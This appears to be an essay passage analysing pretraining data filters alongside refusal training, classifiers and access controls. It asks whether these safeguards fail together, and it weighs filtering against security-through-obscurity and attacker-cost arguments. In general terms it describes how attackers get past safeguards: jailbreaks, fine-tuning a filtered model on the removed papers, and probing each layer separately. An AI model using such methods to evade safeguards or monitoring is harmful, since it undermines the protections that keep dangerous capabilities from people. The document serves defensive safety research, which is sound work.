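Alotaibi and Ahmed note that testing whether safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed. The obvious way to do this is to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered, add the same additional safeguards to both, and attack every combination of model and safeguards.

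In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 small models that others had pretrained on 25 selections of text, with three models per selection. They gave each model the same safety training twice, in separate runs, and compared which jailbreak prompts worked on the resulting models. Results for two copies of the same pretrained model had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed.

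If different jailbreaks worked on one filtered and one unfiltered model, most of the difference could be due to chance in pretraining. Starting both models from the same random seed would not fix this. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with its original seed, the new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models with different seeds did. The comparison therefore needs several models of each kind, perhaps three.

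Researchers would then test each model with refusal training on or off and with classifiers on or off, which gives four versions of each model and 24 in all. They could also add circuit breaking. Access controls determine what an attacker can do, so rather than switching them on or off, it would make more sense to repeat the tests for someone who can only send prompts, a customer who can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and someone who has the weights.

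The researchers should measure whether the attacker gets a correct and useful answer. Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal, which suited their question but would be a poor choice here, since a filtered model may comply and get everything wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed had an automated grader assess how harmful each answer was, but a second grader often disagreed with it. Questions about proxy knowledge with known answers would avoid much of this problem. The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a miss, because Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a human reviewer counted as stopping it.

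Researchers should credit the filter only with stopping attacks that work on the unfiltered models. Otherwise the filter, like the probe on Llama 2, would look effective because it "stopped" attacks that would have failed anyway. Researchers also need to run each attack at least three times without safeguards to measure how much agreement comes from the requests themselves. On Llama 2, two runs gave a baseline φ of 0.504, which seemed to confirm the earlier result, but a third run lowered the average to 0.304, which no longer supported it.

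Independent failure is harder to test for when the classifier is good, because it misses few attacks. If it misses 1 percent, a test with 1,000 attacks yields about 10 misses. If the pretraining filter fails on 3 of those 10, its true failure rate on such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, so the filter could be very useful or nearly useless. With 10,000 attacks and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 percent.

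The last step is to attack the complete system, using people or programs that know about the filter and can search for documents to replace what it removed. Researchers should record how much effort each success took, including time spent finding documents, and compare it with the effort needed to beat the same system without the filter. If the difference is small, the filter adds little, even if its φ with the classifiers is zero.

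Expense may be one reason nobody has done this. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, pretraining six models of the size O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $375,000 in computing, and attacking the models would add to that. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they may contain too little knowledge of biology for a filter to make a measurable difference.

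## What could make a filter fail together with, or weaken, the other safeguards?

Even without that experiment, the way developers build their safeguards suggests that some will fail together. Loss of the weights is one shared cause. Others arise earlier, when a developer decides what counts as hazardous, labels examples and chooses a test.

### A hazard missing from the definition

Filters, refusal training and classifiers all depend on much the same description of what counts as hazardous, so a gap in that description can weaken all three. Suppose a company's description covers diseases of people and livestock but not crops. The filter then keeps papers on wheat fungus, the refusal examples include no questions about it, and the classifier learns to allow such questions as ordinary farming. All three layers work as designed, but none hinders someone who wants to destroy a harvest. Access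 controls would help only if they applied to everyone regardless of subject, as identity checks do.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to draw such a boundary usually leave gray areas that people can exploit. Instead of drawing one themselves, they used WMDP-Bio as their target, an exam whose six categories include virology, viral vectors, enhanced pandemic pathogens and bioterrorism in general. This is sensible for an experiment, but if a company adopted the exam as its definition, every layer would have the same omissions as the exam.

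There is some evidence that developers reuse methods across layers. For their filter, Chen and colleagues chose a "constitutional classifier", a language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful text using written rules called a constitution. Anthropic had already used the technique to check prompts and answers while people use a model, and Chen and colleagues cite that earlier work for the method and a sample constitution. They do not say whether the filter and the company's live classifiers followed the same rules, so it is conjecture that both share a gap in how they define harmful text. Reuse also has advantages, since few people are qualified to write such rules and two sets might contradict each other.

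A gap in the filter lasts longer than the same gap in the classifier. Once someone notices that both omit threats to crops, the company can retrain the classifier, but the model has already been trained on what the filter let through.

Software security has a similar problem. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass every check against it and still be unsafe. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) analyzes this problem for cases where AI models write, defend and test a program. It recommends that the people responsible for the underlying need review the specification, and that testers plant cases drawn from that need. For a model developer, this could mean asking biologists who have not read the company's definition to list hazards, then testing every layer with several examples of each. The biologists would probably include hazards to crops, but this method would not catch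 a hazard that no expert has thought of.

### The same labels in several places

With a good definition, developers still have to label thousands of documents, and they increasingly leave this work to language models. If one model labels the data for several layers, its mistakes can end up in all of them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used Claude models at nearly every step. Claude decided which features of text counted as medical and labeled whole documents for the document filter. It also removed non-medical articles from the medical test set, graded the trained models' answers to health questions, and judged which answers were refusals. Suppose Claude had wrongly treated dentistry as non-medical. The filter would have left dentistry in the training data, but the cleaned test set would not have revealed the gap because it would have contained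 no dentistry either. The researchers had some protection because they also tested the models on medical exams written for people.

A classifier doesn't always copy every error in its labels. Rathi and Radford trained a large classifier on labels from a deliberately weak one. The large classifier outperformed the weak one at labeling individual tokens but did worse at labeling whole documents. A good token classifier can apparently average out some mistakes in its labels, but probably not one that is there every time, such as the one about dentistry. Rathi and Radford also scored both classifiers against labels that Claude had helped produce, so errors they shared with Claude would not have lowered their scores.

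Ghanem proposes a measure that would detect shared errors of this kind. Adapted to filtering, it compares a classifier's miss rate on hazardous documents that got past the filter with its miss rate on hazardous documents that someone else collected:

ratio = (miss rate on what the filter let through) / (miss rate on an independent collection)

If the classifier misses 10 percent of the independent collection and 40 percent of the documents that got past the filter, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the documents the filter missed are no harder for the classifier than those in the independent collection. This test needs no new pretraining, so it would cost far less than training several models. But it compares the two detectors on documents, whereas a live classifier has to judge conversations.

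A high ratio may be due to shared labels, or, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies, the documents that got past the filter may be hard for any detector to catch. To find out which, a developer could train a second classifier on labels from a different source and see whether its ratio is lower.

One remedy is to use different labelers for different layers. Ghanem warns that buying a labeling model from a second company may not be enough, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Human experts and simple word lists are more likely to make different mistakes than a second company's model is. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list written by a Llama model and a classifier trained partly on expert-labeled documents, but both relied on the WMDP project's idea of what to look for.

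### One exam for every layer

O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's word list, the papers for their fine-tuning attack and their test questions from WMDP. Chen and colleagues had Claude answer WMDP questions to create the harmful documents on which they compared detectors, then used WMDP questions to test the finished model. Any hazard that WMDP omits is therefore likely to be missing from both the filter and the test, which makes the filter look more complete than it is. Using WMDP papers in the attack has the opposite effect, because it gives the attacker material that matches the test. A company that also uses WMDP questions to check its refusals and classifiers will overrate those safeguards too.

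A test shared by several safeguards can also measure the wrong thing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full WMDP-Bio exam, which is higher than the score of O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model. A model that uses this shortcut can seem to know biology it doesn't, which makes a filter look less effective than it is. But a safeguard that only stops a model from using the shortcut could lower the model's score from 46 percent to about 25 without removing any knowledge of biology. A developer who tested every safeguard this way might believe that several remove knowledge when none does.

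O'Brien and colleagues report a failed experiment that shows how loosely the score can be tied to knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models harder to attack. One version contained errors that a nonexpert would not notice, and the other was full of misplaced high-school cell biology. Adding these documents near the end of pretraining often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the exam.

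A test may also have overstated how well Chen and colleagues' top-ranked detector works, since the detector did not help on real pretraining data. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, and the same model had written the test documents. Ghanem cites research in which language models recognized and favored their own writing, which might explain the ranking. But other detectors built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked lower, so this explanation is only a guess.

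O'Brien and colleagues' two stricter versions of the exam are a partial remedy. One removes the guessable questions and the other hides the answer options, but neither covers hazards that the original exam left out. To cover those, a developer needs questions and tasks from people who had no part in building the safeguards, and has to keep those test items out of the training data.

### Rebuilding what the filter removed

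A strong enough model may be able to infer some of the removed material from what remains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various named ones. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of how some fictitious chatbots behave, but not on conversations with them. After seeing sample replies, GPT-4o correctly named at least one of the chatbots.

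Other results are less worrying. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models were poor at combining facts from their training into a new one, whether the training had presented those facts together or apart. Training on examples of reasoning did not help much. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble retrieving the relevant facts. The models were also poor at transferring knowledge between languages.

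These findings may not conflict. The model that identified Paris had presumably read a great deal about Paris in pretraining and only had to work out which city the distances described. GPT-4o had likewise read about the chatbot it named. A hazard filter tries to remove this kind of background knowledge about dangerous subjects. Some of what it removes also can't be deduced. A city's location can be calculated from enough distances, but learning the result of a laboratory experiment often requires running the experiment or hearing from someone who was there.

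None of these studies removed hazardous science and tested whether a model could rebuild it, so this common cause remains conjecture. It is likely to become more plausible as models get better at reasoning, and current models already reason far better than those in the studies, which date from 2025 or earlier. Small amounts of hazardous text that the filter misses may also help a model rebuild what was removed. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

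Whether the other layers would fail along with the filter depends on how a model rebuilds the filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford expect an advanced model to need a lot of written reasoning to make up for what it never learned. This would give a classifier more text to inspect, so it might become more effective as the filter weakens. But the model that identified Paris wrote out no reasoning, and a long derivation might consist of steps that each look like ordinary chemistry. In either case, a jump in reasoning ability could weaken both layers. To guard against this, a developer would have to retest the filter with every more capable model, let the model reason at length during the test, and have the classifier judge the whole derivation instead of one message at a time.

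### Why a filtered model may refuse better

Filtering can also change the other layers directly. In Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment, 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained to refuse health questions. Token filtering doubled correct refusals, while document filtering made the model refuse ordinary requests too. The health questions were common search-engine queries, and the ordinary requests came from a general set of instructions. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

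Rathi and Radford explain this result by arguing that the filtered model has an easier task, because it only has to distinguish the kind of text it was trained on from the kind it was not, and refuse when a question looks unfamiliar. The result is surprising because one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognize it and refuse.

Probes trained on the models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. But in the filtered models, they separated neurology text from infectious disease text poorly, as we would expect if both topics were merely unfamiliar to the models.

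A milder form of token filtering fits the same explanation. The model still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them, so the words were not wholly unfamiliar to it, and it refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering may have done poorly for a similar reason, since it leaves many medical words in documents that are mainly about other things. Rathi and Radford did not test that possibility.

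If they are right, the improvement has limits. A model that can't tell removed subjects apart can't refuse questions about weapons while answering ones about vaccines, unless the filter kept the vaccine material. The same weakness could affect a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested. On a filtered model, it might detect that a conversation is about virology but not whether it is dangerous. A separate classifier built on an unfiltered model would avoid this problem.

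Refusals that depend on unfamiliarity may also fail together with the filter. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on the papers the filter removed restores some of the knowledge and also makes the subject familiar, which could stop the model from refusing. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. The model might also start refusing harmless questions about subjects that happened to be rare in its training data, which the ordinary requests in the experiment would not have revealed.

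### Why toxic text is different

Rathi and Radford cite work by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognizing it and harder to train to respond to it properly. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar experiments by Maini and colleagues, in which models pretrained on filtered data sometimes resisted certain prompt attacks less well after safety training than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models were vulnerable to attacks that put examples in the prompt.

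*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behavior more than removing discussion of misbehaving AI did. The researchers still see a use for filtering technical subjects, and suggest that developers might combine selective filtering with added examples of good behavior and context that reframes the bad examples.

The difference may be between precise knowledge and general tendencies, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect. To explain a laboratory procedure, a model needs facts that appear in few documents, and a filter can remove most of those documents. Insulting someone takes ordinary words and a general idea of how people quarrel, which no filter could remove without ruining the model.

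Rathi and Radford's account of refusals leads to the same conclusion. A model pretrained without toxic documents has still seen nearly all the words in an insult, so the insult does not look unfamiliar. To recognize the insult, the model has to understand how the words are used, and the filter has removed the examples that would have taught it this.

This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in model size, data and attacks. A fair test would remove a technical subject from one copy of a corpus and a type of behavior from another, then give the models trained on each the same refusal training. Some subjects may fall between these two categories. For example, much of the code in a hacking tool is ordinary code with a hostile purpose, so a model that has never seen such tools might be worse both at using them and at noticing when someone asks for one.

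### More guards, less security

People's responses to a new safeguard can weaken the others even if it works as intended. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this might backfire. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes his three reasons: a new safeguard may share a fault with the existing ones or introduce another, people may neglect a job they expect others to do, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

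Sagan's example of a new fault was a guard who secretly works for the attackers. The more guards a plant hires, the more likely it is that one of them is such a person. A pretraining filter introduces a comparable danger, because sorting out hazardous documents also collects them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter had removed. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues rejected relied on a model they had trained on harmful text to recognize more of it. An employee or thief who copied a collection of hazardous documents along with the weights would have the material needed to undo the filter. A developer can reduce the danger by deleting the collection or storing it where nobody with access to the weights can reach it.

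Norman's example of neglected responsibility is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. In an AI company, the people who maintain the filter might tolerate leaks because they expect the classifiers to catch them, while the people who maintain the classifiers might spend less time on biology because they rely on the filter.

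How much harm this does depends on how much each person slackens. Sagan modeled a case in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on the size of the effect, and tried milder assumptions. If each of n guards would stop an attack with probability e, and their chances are otherwise independent, the whole force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The formula gives the following results.

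| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies e by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies e by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, adding a third guard already does slight harm and adding a sixth is disastrous, but under the mildest assumption, adding guards keeps helping. Bunn accepts Sagan's warning but points out that it doesn't show that adding guards would be a mistake. The warning applies to filters too, but it likewise doesn't show that adding one would be a mistake.

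In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three problems. Infiltrators made security fall after an initial rise. Neglect alone only made the guards less efficient, but it made the infiltration worse because managers hired more people to compensate. Greater risk-taking did not reduce security by itself, but it led managers to keep adding risky facilities until the system had little margin left. These results depend on curves that Ghaffarzadegan chose, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

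### Would a filter make developers careless?

Having a filter might lead a developer to relax its monitoring, or to release model weights it would otherwise have withheld, though this is conjecture. Kyle O'Brien has a similar worry, that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but we can't tell from this whether it would have released them later, or not at all, if it hadn't cut the data.

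Relaxing the classifier slightly could cancel the filter's benefit if the two tend to miss the same attacks. In the earlier invented example, the classifier misses 10 percent of attacks and the filter 30 percent, so 3 percent get past both if they fail independently. The classifier's miss rate could then rise to 33 percent before the pair missed as many attacks as the original classifier alone. But if φ is 0.4 and stays there, a rise to about 13 percent is enough, and a developer might not notice a change that small.

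Releasing the weights is a much larger step because it removes other layers of defense. The filter is a gain if the developer would have released the weights anyway, but if the filter is the reason for the release, it has to make up for every layer removed.

If a filter does keep dangerous virology out of a model, the developer could reasonably loosen refusals that frustrate legitimate biologists. Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's list, which is that conscientious workers get around security measures that stop them from doing their jobs. Scientists who can't use an overcautious model may likewise push for exemptions or switch to a model with fewer safeguards. But relaxing other layers is dangerous if the developer has overrated the filter, perhaps because it relied on an exam with the same blind spots.

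Nuclear regulators limit this kind of trade with what Bunn calls a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a facility must defeat. Mock attackers then test whether it can. A model developer could likewise set a minimum for each layer and test it with the others switched off, so that the developer could not use a good filter to justify a worse classifier. The developer would need to test refusal training on the filtered model, since filtering may change its effect. The developer would also have to test the complete system, because layers that pass separately can still miss the same attacks.

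Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they neglect their duties. Guards also know when an exercise is under way, which may make them more alert than usual. Testing an AI company's monitoring shortly before a release would have the same weakness, so some tests should be unannounced and run during normal operation.

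Fixed standards can still be too low. Bunn writes that in April 2003, after a contentious process, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised its standard for the threat that power plants must be able to defend against. The new standard was secret, but it reportedly assumed far fewer attackers than there were on September 11. Plant operators had to pay to meet it, so they had a reason to want it low. A developer that sets its own standards for filters and classifiers has a similar reason to keep them low.

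## Is filtering security through obscurity, and does raising attacker cost work?

A developer that publishes its standards for filters and classifiers lets outsiders judge whether those standards are too low, but it also shows attackers what defenses they face. Security engineers argued about this trade-off long before computers existed. Critics draw on that argument when they compare filtering to security through obscurity, but the principle behind the slogan is narrower than the slogan suggests.

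### What Kerckhoffs asked for

Discussions of security through obscurity usually start with Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, which listed six requirements for a cipher system that French commanders could use by telegraph throughout a long war. One requirement was that the system must not need secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy would do no harm. Kerckhoffs meant that the tables, code books and machines should not have to be hidden. The key, which the correspondents memorize and can change, stays secret.

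His reason was practical, since many officers would carry the system and the enemy might capture one of them in any battle. He wanted the army to choose a method it could teach openly in its schools and that neighboring countries were welcome to copy.

Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that was unbreakable in practice, and thought mathematical certainty impossible for a system the enemy knows. He therefore accepted a cipher that could be broken in theory, as long as breaking it took enough effort.

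He thought a military cipher should take more than a few hours to break. Some experts of his day considered three or four hours enough, arguing that military orders matter no longer than that. He replied that some messages stay valuable much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has broken one message can also instantly read every later message that uses the same key. Commanders could change the key, but he thought it unwise to count on this during a long campaign.

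### Is a filter obscure?

A filter passes Kerckhoffs's test because its developer can publish the word list, the classifier and the threshold without putting any of the removed text back into the model. O'Brien and colleagues described theirs in detail. An attacker who reads such a description learns which subjects are missing, and perhaps how to search a public database for them, but still has to find the material and give it to the model. A secret list of phrases that a classifier blocks would fail the test, because anyone who saw the list could word a request to avoid those phrases.

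The removed material is a bigger problem. In a cipher, the only secret is the key. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) generalizes this to any security system, on the grounds that every secret is a possible point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. The material a filter withholds does badly on both counts. It runs to thousands of documents, many of them in libraries and public databases. If somebody posts a good collection of them, the developer can't replace the facts about viruses the way one would replace a key.

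Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out a related principle for computers in a 1975 paper, excerpted for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). They wrote that protection mechanisms should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on the ignorance of potential attackers. A filter does depend on attackers' ignorance, but of biology rather than of the filter. It barely hinders someone who already has the right papers and knows which ones matter. Filtering therefore works differently from security through obscurity, but the two are partly alike in whom they stop.

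### Obscurity as extra work

In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder reported that people used to military security often disagreed with them. Those people accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but still wanted its design kept secret because secrecy can make breaking in harder and especially more likely to be detected.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, which is how much work it takes to get around a mechanism compared with a potential attacker's resources. Sometimes it is easy to calculate. For example, guessing a four-letter password takes at most 26⁴ = 456,976 tries. But they warned that you can't calculate it for most mechanisms, because attackers look for implementation mistakes, and nobody can say how long that search will take.

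The minimum cost of defeating filtering is also hard to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack cost $50, but a cheaper method may exist. In a comment on a 2008 blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave this difficulty as a reason to keep keys secret instead of algorithms, since you can calculate the odds that someone guesses a random key but not the odds that they guess which algorithm you use.

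In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, Gene Spafford of Purdue University argues that people now misuse the slogan "no security through obscurity." He takes some of the blame for its popularity, because he used it in talks in 1990 and in *Practical Unix Security*, which he wrote with Simson Garfinkel in 1991. In his view, obscurity makes attackers work harder, and the probing this requires may give them away. Most software contains flaws that no attacker has found yet, and its users are safer while those flaws remain undiscovered.

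Spafford objects to secrecy as the main protection because little protection remains once the secret is out. He recommends several layers of protection, so that a system can tolerate the discovery of a flaw until someone fixes it. By this standard, a filter is a reasonable extra layer on a closed-weight model, but on an open-weight model, where few other protections last, it comes close to being the kind of main protection he warns against.

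US government guidance makes the same distinction. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2008 *Guide to General Server Security* recommends that security not depend on the secrecy of a system's design. It also recommends that servers stop announcing their operating system and version, though a footnote acknowledges that this deters novices but not skilled attackers. The guide suggests unusual directory names as well. An intruder who looks for the usual names wastes time, and the failed attempts make detection more likely.

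NIST also advises administrators to remove services they don't need instead of switching them off, because an intruder who changes the settings can turn a disabled service back on but not one that has been removed. This advice fits filtering better, since refusal training is like switching a service off and filtering is like removing it. However, an intruder with enough control can install missing software, just as an attacker can supply a filtered model with the missing papers.

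### When does secrecy help?

Experts also disagree about whether publishing security flaws does more good than harm. *Debating Full Disclosure* argues that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports that the effort put into finding flaws has not clearly improved software quality. It argues that without such an improvement, there is no reason to think disclosure reduces the overall cost of break-ins.

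Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) tries to explain when disclosure improves security and when secrecy does. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, he described the question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalizes. His model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
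| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Different facts about a filter belong in different cells. The filter's design belongs in the open-source cell, because publishing it lets outside biologists spot gaps, such as missing crop diseases, and helps attackers only modestly. An expert's selection of the most dangerous papers belongs in the military cell, since it would help attackers greatly and few defenders need it. News that a particular filter has a serious gap belongs in the information-sharing cell, because other developers need it but attackers could also use it. Papers that anyone can find with a simple search are already in the public domain, and withholding them from a model protects mainly against people who wouldn't search or wouldn't understand what they found.

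Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and works badly when attackers can probe many times with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, encryption and mass-market software. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that his model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A downloaded model is a very bad case for secrecy by this measure, because attackers can test it privately as often as they like and every copy has the same gaps.

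### Who gives up?

Defenders of filtering can accept all this and still argue that extra work deters people. The simplest account is that an attacker goes ahead when

p × G > C

where G is what success is worth to the attacker, p is the chance of success, and C is the attacker cost. NIST applies a similar rule from the defender's side, advising that breaking into a system should take more work than the attacker would gain from it.

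Suppose a curious amateur would pay $100 for dangerous instructions and has a 20 percent chance of getting them. The attempt is worth $20, so an extra $50 in computing costs would deter them. A well-funded group might value the same instructions at $1 million and have only a 1 percent chance of getting them. Its attempt is worth $10,000, so an extra $50 would not deter it. The group would go ahead even if undoing the filter cost $8,000, the upper figure for Maiwald and colleagues' attack if it became 100 times more expensive. But if the filter also halved the group's chance of success, the attempt would be worth only $5,000, less than the $8,000 needed to undo the filter.

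*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) gives an example of protection that works on most people. A DVD player needs a key to decrypt the film, so every disc has to carry that key, and the copy protection depends on hiding it. A sophisticated attacker can easily find the key, but most customers can't. When someone works out the hiding place, the industry changes the product or sues the distributors of copying software, and the protection works for a while longer. Film studios can tolerate these failures because each illegal copy costs them little. The same success rate would be much less reassuring if one failure could start an epidemic.

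Pavlovic used such cases to question how cryptographers imagine attackers. Since the 1970s they have assumed that attackers have limited computing power, but that if a feasible attack program exists, someone will write it. He proposed measuring an attack's "logical complexity", the number of steps needed to find it from a description of the system, as opposed to the number needed to run it. An attack that takes a second to run might take years to devise. Ideally, a defender who sees the attack could then fix the system with little effort.

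Filtering relies on a similar difference, because the fine-tuning takes hours but choosing the right papers may take an expert. The developer can't easily fix the problem after a successful attack, though, because it can't take back the papers or the copies of the model.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has used the economics of attacks to explain why so many people with weak passwords come to no harm. A criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average. An attack that needs effort for each victim can lose money overall, even if it would be profitable against some of them. A small extra cost per victim can therefore prevent much ordinary crime.

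Someone who wants to kill many people doesn't have to make a profit. They need to succeed only once, and they may not care what it costs or whether the police identify them afterwards. If G is practically unlimited, no increase in C makes the attempt unattractive.

Filtering can stop even a fanatic if it makes an attack require more money, time or skill than they can get. Almost anyone can find $50, but a small group may have nobody who can recognize which virology papers are useful, and may be unable to recruit such a person without someone reporting the attempt.

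Extra cost also changes the mix of people who persist. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which hackers choose which system to search for flaws, and only closed systems cost anything to examine. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find. Malicious ones exploit or sell them, which usually pays better, so they are more willing to bear the cost of examining a closed system.

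Park and Park look for equilibria, in which no hacker could do better by choosing differently. If a fraction β of hackers are malicious, they win more than β of the value hackers get from closed systems and less than β of the value from open ones. With enough hackers, a malicious one is also more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result depends on the assumption that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free.

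This doesn't show that filtering backfires, because a filter doesn't make a model harder to inspect, and a scientist who restores a model's knowledge of virology isn't fixing a flaw for everyone else. But a filter should still deter a larger share of curious people than of dangerous ones. Suppose 990 curious people and 10 dangerous ones seek hazardous help from a model, and the filter makes 970 of the curious people and 2 of the dangerous ones give up. The number of people trying falls by 97 percent, but the number of dangerous people still trying falls by only 20 percent. A developer that counted attempts would greatly overestimate how much safer the filter had made the public.

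### Adding or multiplying

A second layer can add a lot of work for an attacker or only a little, depending on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose an attacker must get past three layers, and only one of ten methods works against each. If they find out after every try whether they got past that layer, they need at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries. If they find out only whether the whole attack succeeded, they may need up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A fourth layer would add up to 10 tries in the first case and up to 9,000 in the second.

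Wilkins, in *Obscurity is the only security*, compares this to picking a lock. A beginner has to get all five pins into position at once, while an expert sets one pin at a time and never has to start over. McKenzie and colleagues' stage-by-stage attack worked the same way. A developer can make such attacks harder by giving the same response whichever layer stopped a request.

Filtering probably only makes the work harder for an expert. The expert can ask harmless questions about proxy knowledge to see whether the model knows the subject. They can also test a set of documents on an open-weight model at home, where nobody is watching, and deal with a commercial service's classifiers later, so they never have to solve both problems at once.

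A novice gets much less feedback. A filtered model may give a wrong answer with no sign that the answer is unreliable. One of Rathi and Radford's models suggested that bullying causes botulism, which anyone can see is false, but a novice would have no obvious reason to doubt a wrong temperature in a laboratory procedure. The novice may discover the mistake only when the experiment fails, and may not know which step caused the failure. With three doubtful steps and ten plausible versions of each, the novice could need up to 1,000 experiments to find the right combination.

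That would be a serious obstacle, but the same filter might delay an expert by an afternoon. No study has tested whether filtering has this effect. Laboratory work also has intermediate checks, which bring the number of experiments back toward 30. A capable AI agent could help interpret those checks.

### One success can serve many people

So far each attacker has paid separately. But if one person spends an amount F to restore a capability and shares the result with N people, each of whom spends v to use it, the cost per person is

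F / N + v

If F is $8,000, the first term is $8 per user for a thousand users and 8 cents per user for a hundred thousand. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a good collection of papers would cost tens of thousands of dollars, but even that is only a few dollars each when split among ten thousand people. For an open-weight model, the shared result could be a fine-tuned copy that works as soon as someone downloads it. Kerckhoffs saw the same danger in a broken key, since most of the work of reading later messages is already done.

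Hackers have long shared their methods this way. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys* describes how only a few people have the skill to profit from a new attack until someone releases a script that anyone can use. A blog post from the University of Oxford suggests that a home-made system might hold up well against people who depend on such scripts but fail quickly against a capable attacker, though its author calls this little more than a hunch. An open-weight model lacks even that advantage, because all its copies are identical.

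If a collection of papers that defeats the filter circulates widely online, the developer can get it too and train an input classifier to recognize it on the developer's own service. The collection still defeats the filter, but the classifier may catch it. Nobody can make this correction to a model that attackers have downloaded.

A better reply for open-weight models is that skill is harder to share than files. Someone who downloads a repaired model still has to ask useful questions, notice bad advice and work safely in a laboratory. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial managed the core laboratory work.

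I think this reply is right about manual skill but is getting weaker for everything else. People can copy an AI agent's expertise, and some of the models that outperformed Liu and colleagues' experts are free to download. If the person who repairs a model also packages it with search tools and a well-chosen library, anyone who gets the package also gets much of that person's judgment.

### Switching to another model

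Wilkins describes another common use of obscurity, which is moving SSH to a random port. SSH is a program that lets staff log in to a server remotely, and it normally listens on port 22, one of about 65,000 numbered channels. After the move, an attacker has to try about 2¹⁵, or 32,768, more ports on average to find it. Wilkins considers this inconsequential against someone who wants that particular server, because modern tools can scan one port across the entire internet in ten minutes.

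It does even less against an attacker who will settle for any server. If one server in forty has moved, as in his example, the attacker can ignore it and attack the other thirty-nine.

An attacker can get around a filter by fine-tuning the model to undo it, supplying the missing material in the prompt, or switching to an unfiltered model. The filter adds only as much work as the easiest of these requires. Making it a hundred times harder to undo affects only the fine-tuning route, and adds no work for someone who would be satisfied with the free Llama 3.1.

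If many developers filtered the same subjects, attackers would have fewer unfiltered models to switch to. Moonshot has shown that at least one developer of leading open-weight models is willing to filter something. But agreement among most developers may not be enough, since a single strong unfiltered model would give every attacker an alternative. A shared standard could also repeat one mistake in every model. If the standard left out crop diseases, an attacker interested in them could use any model that followed it.

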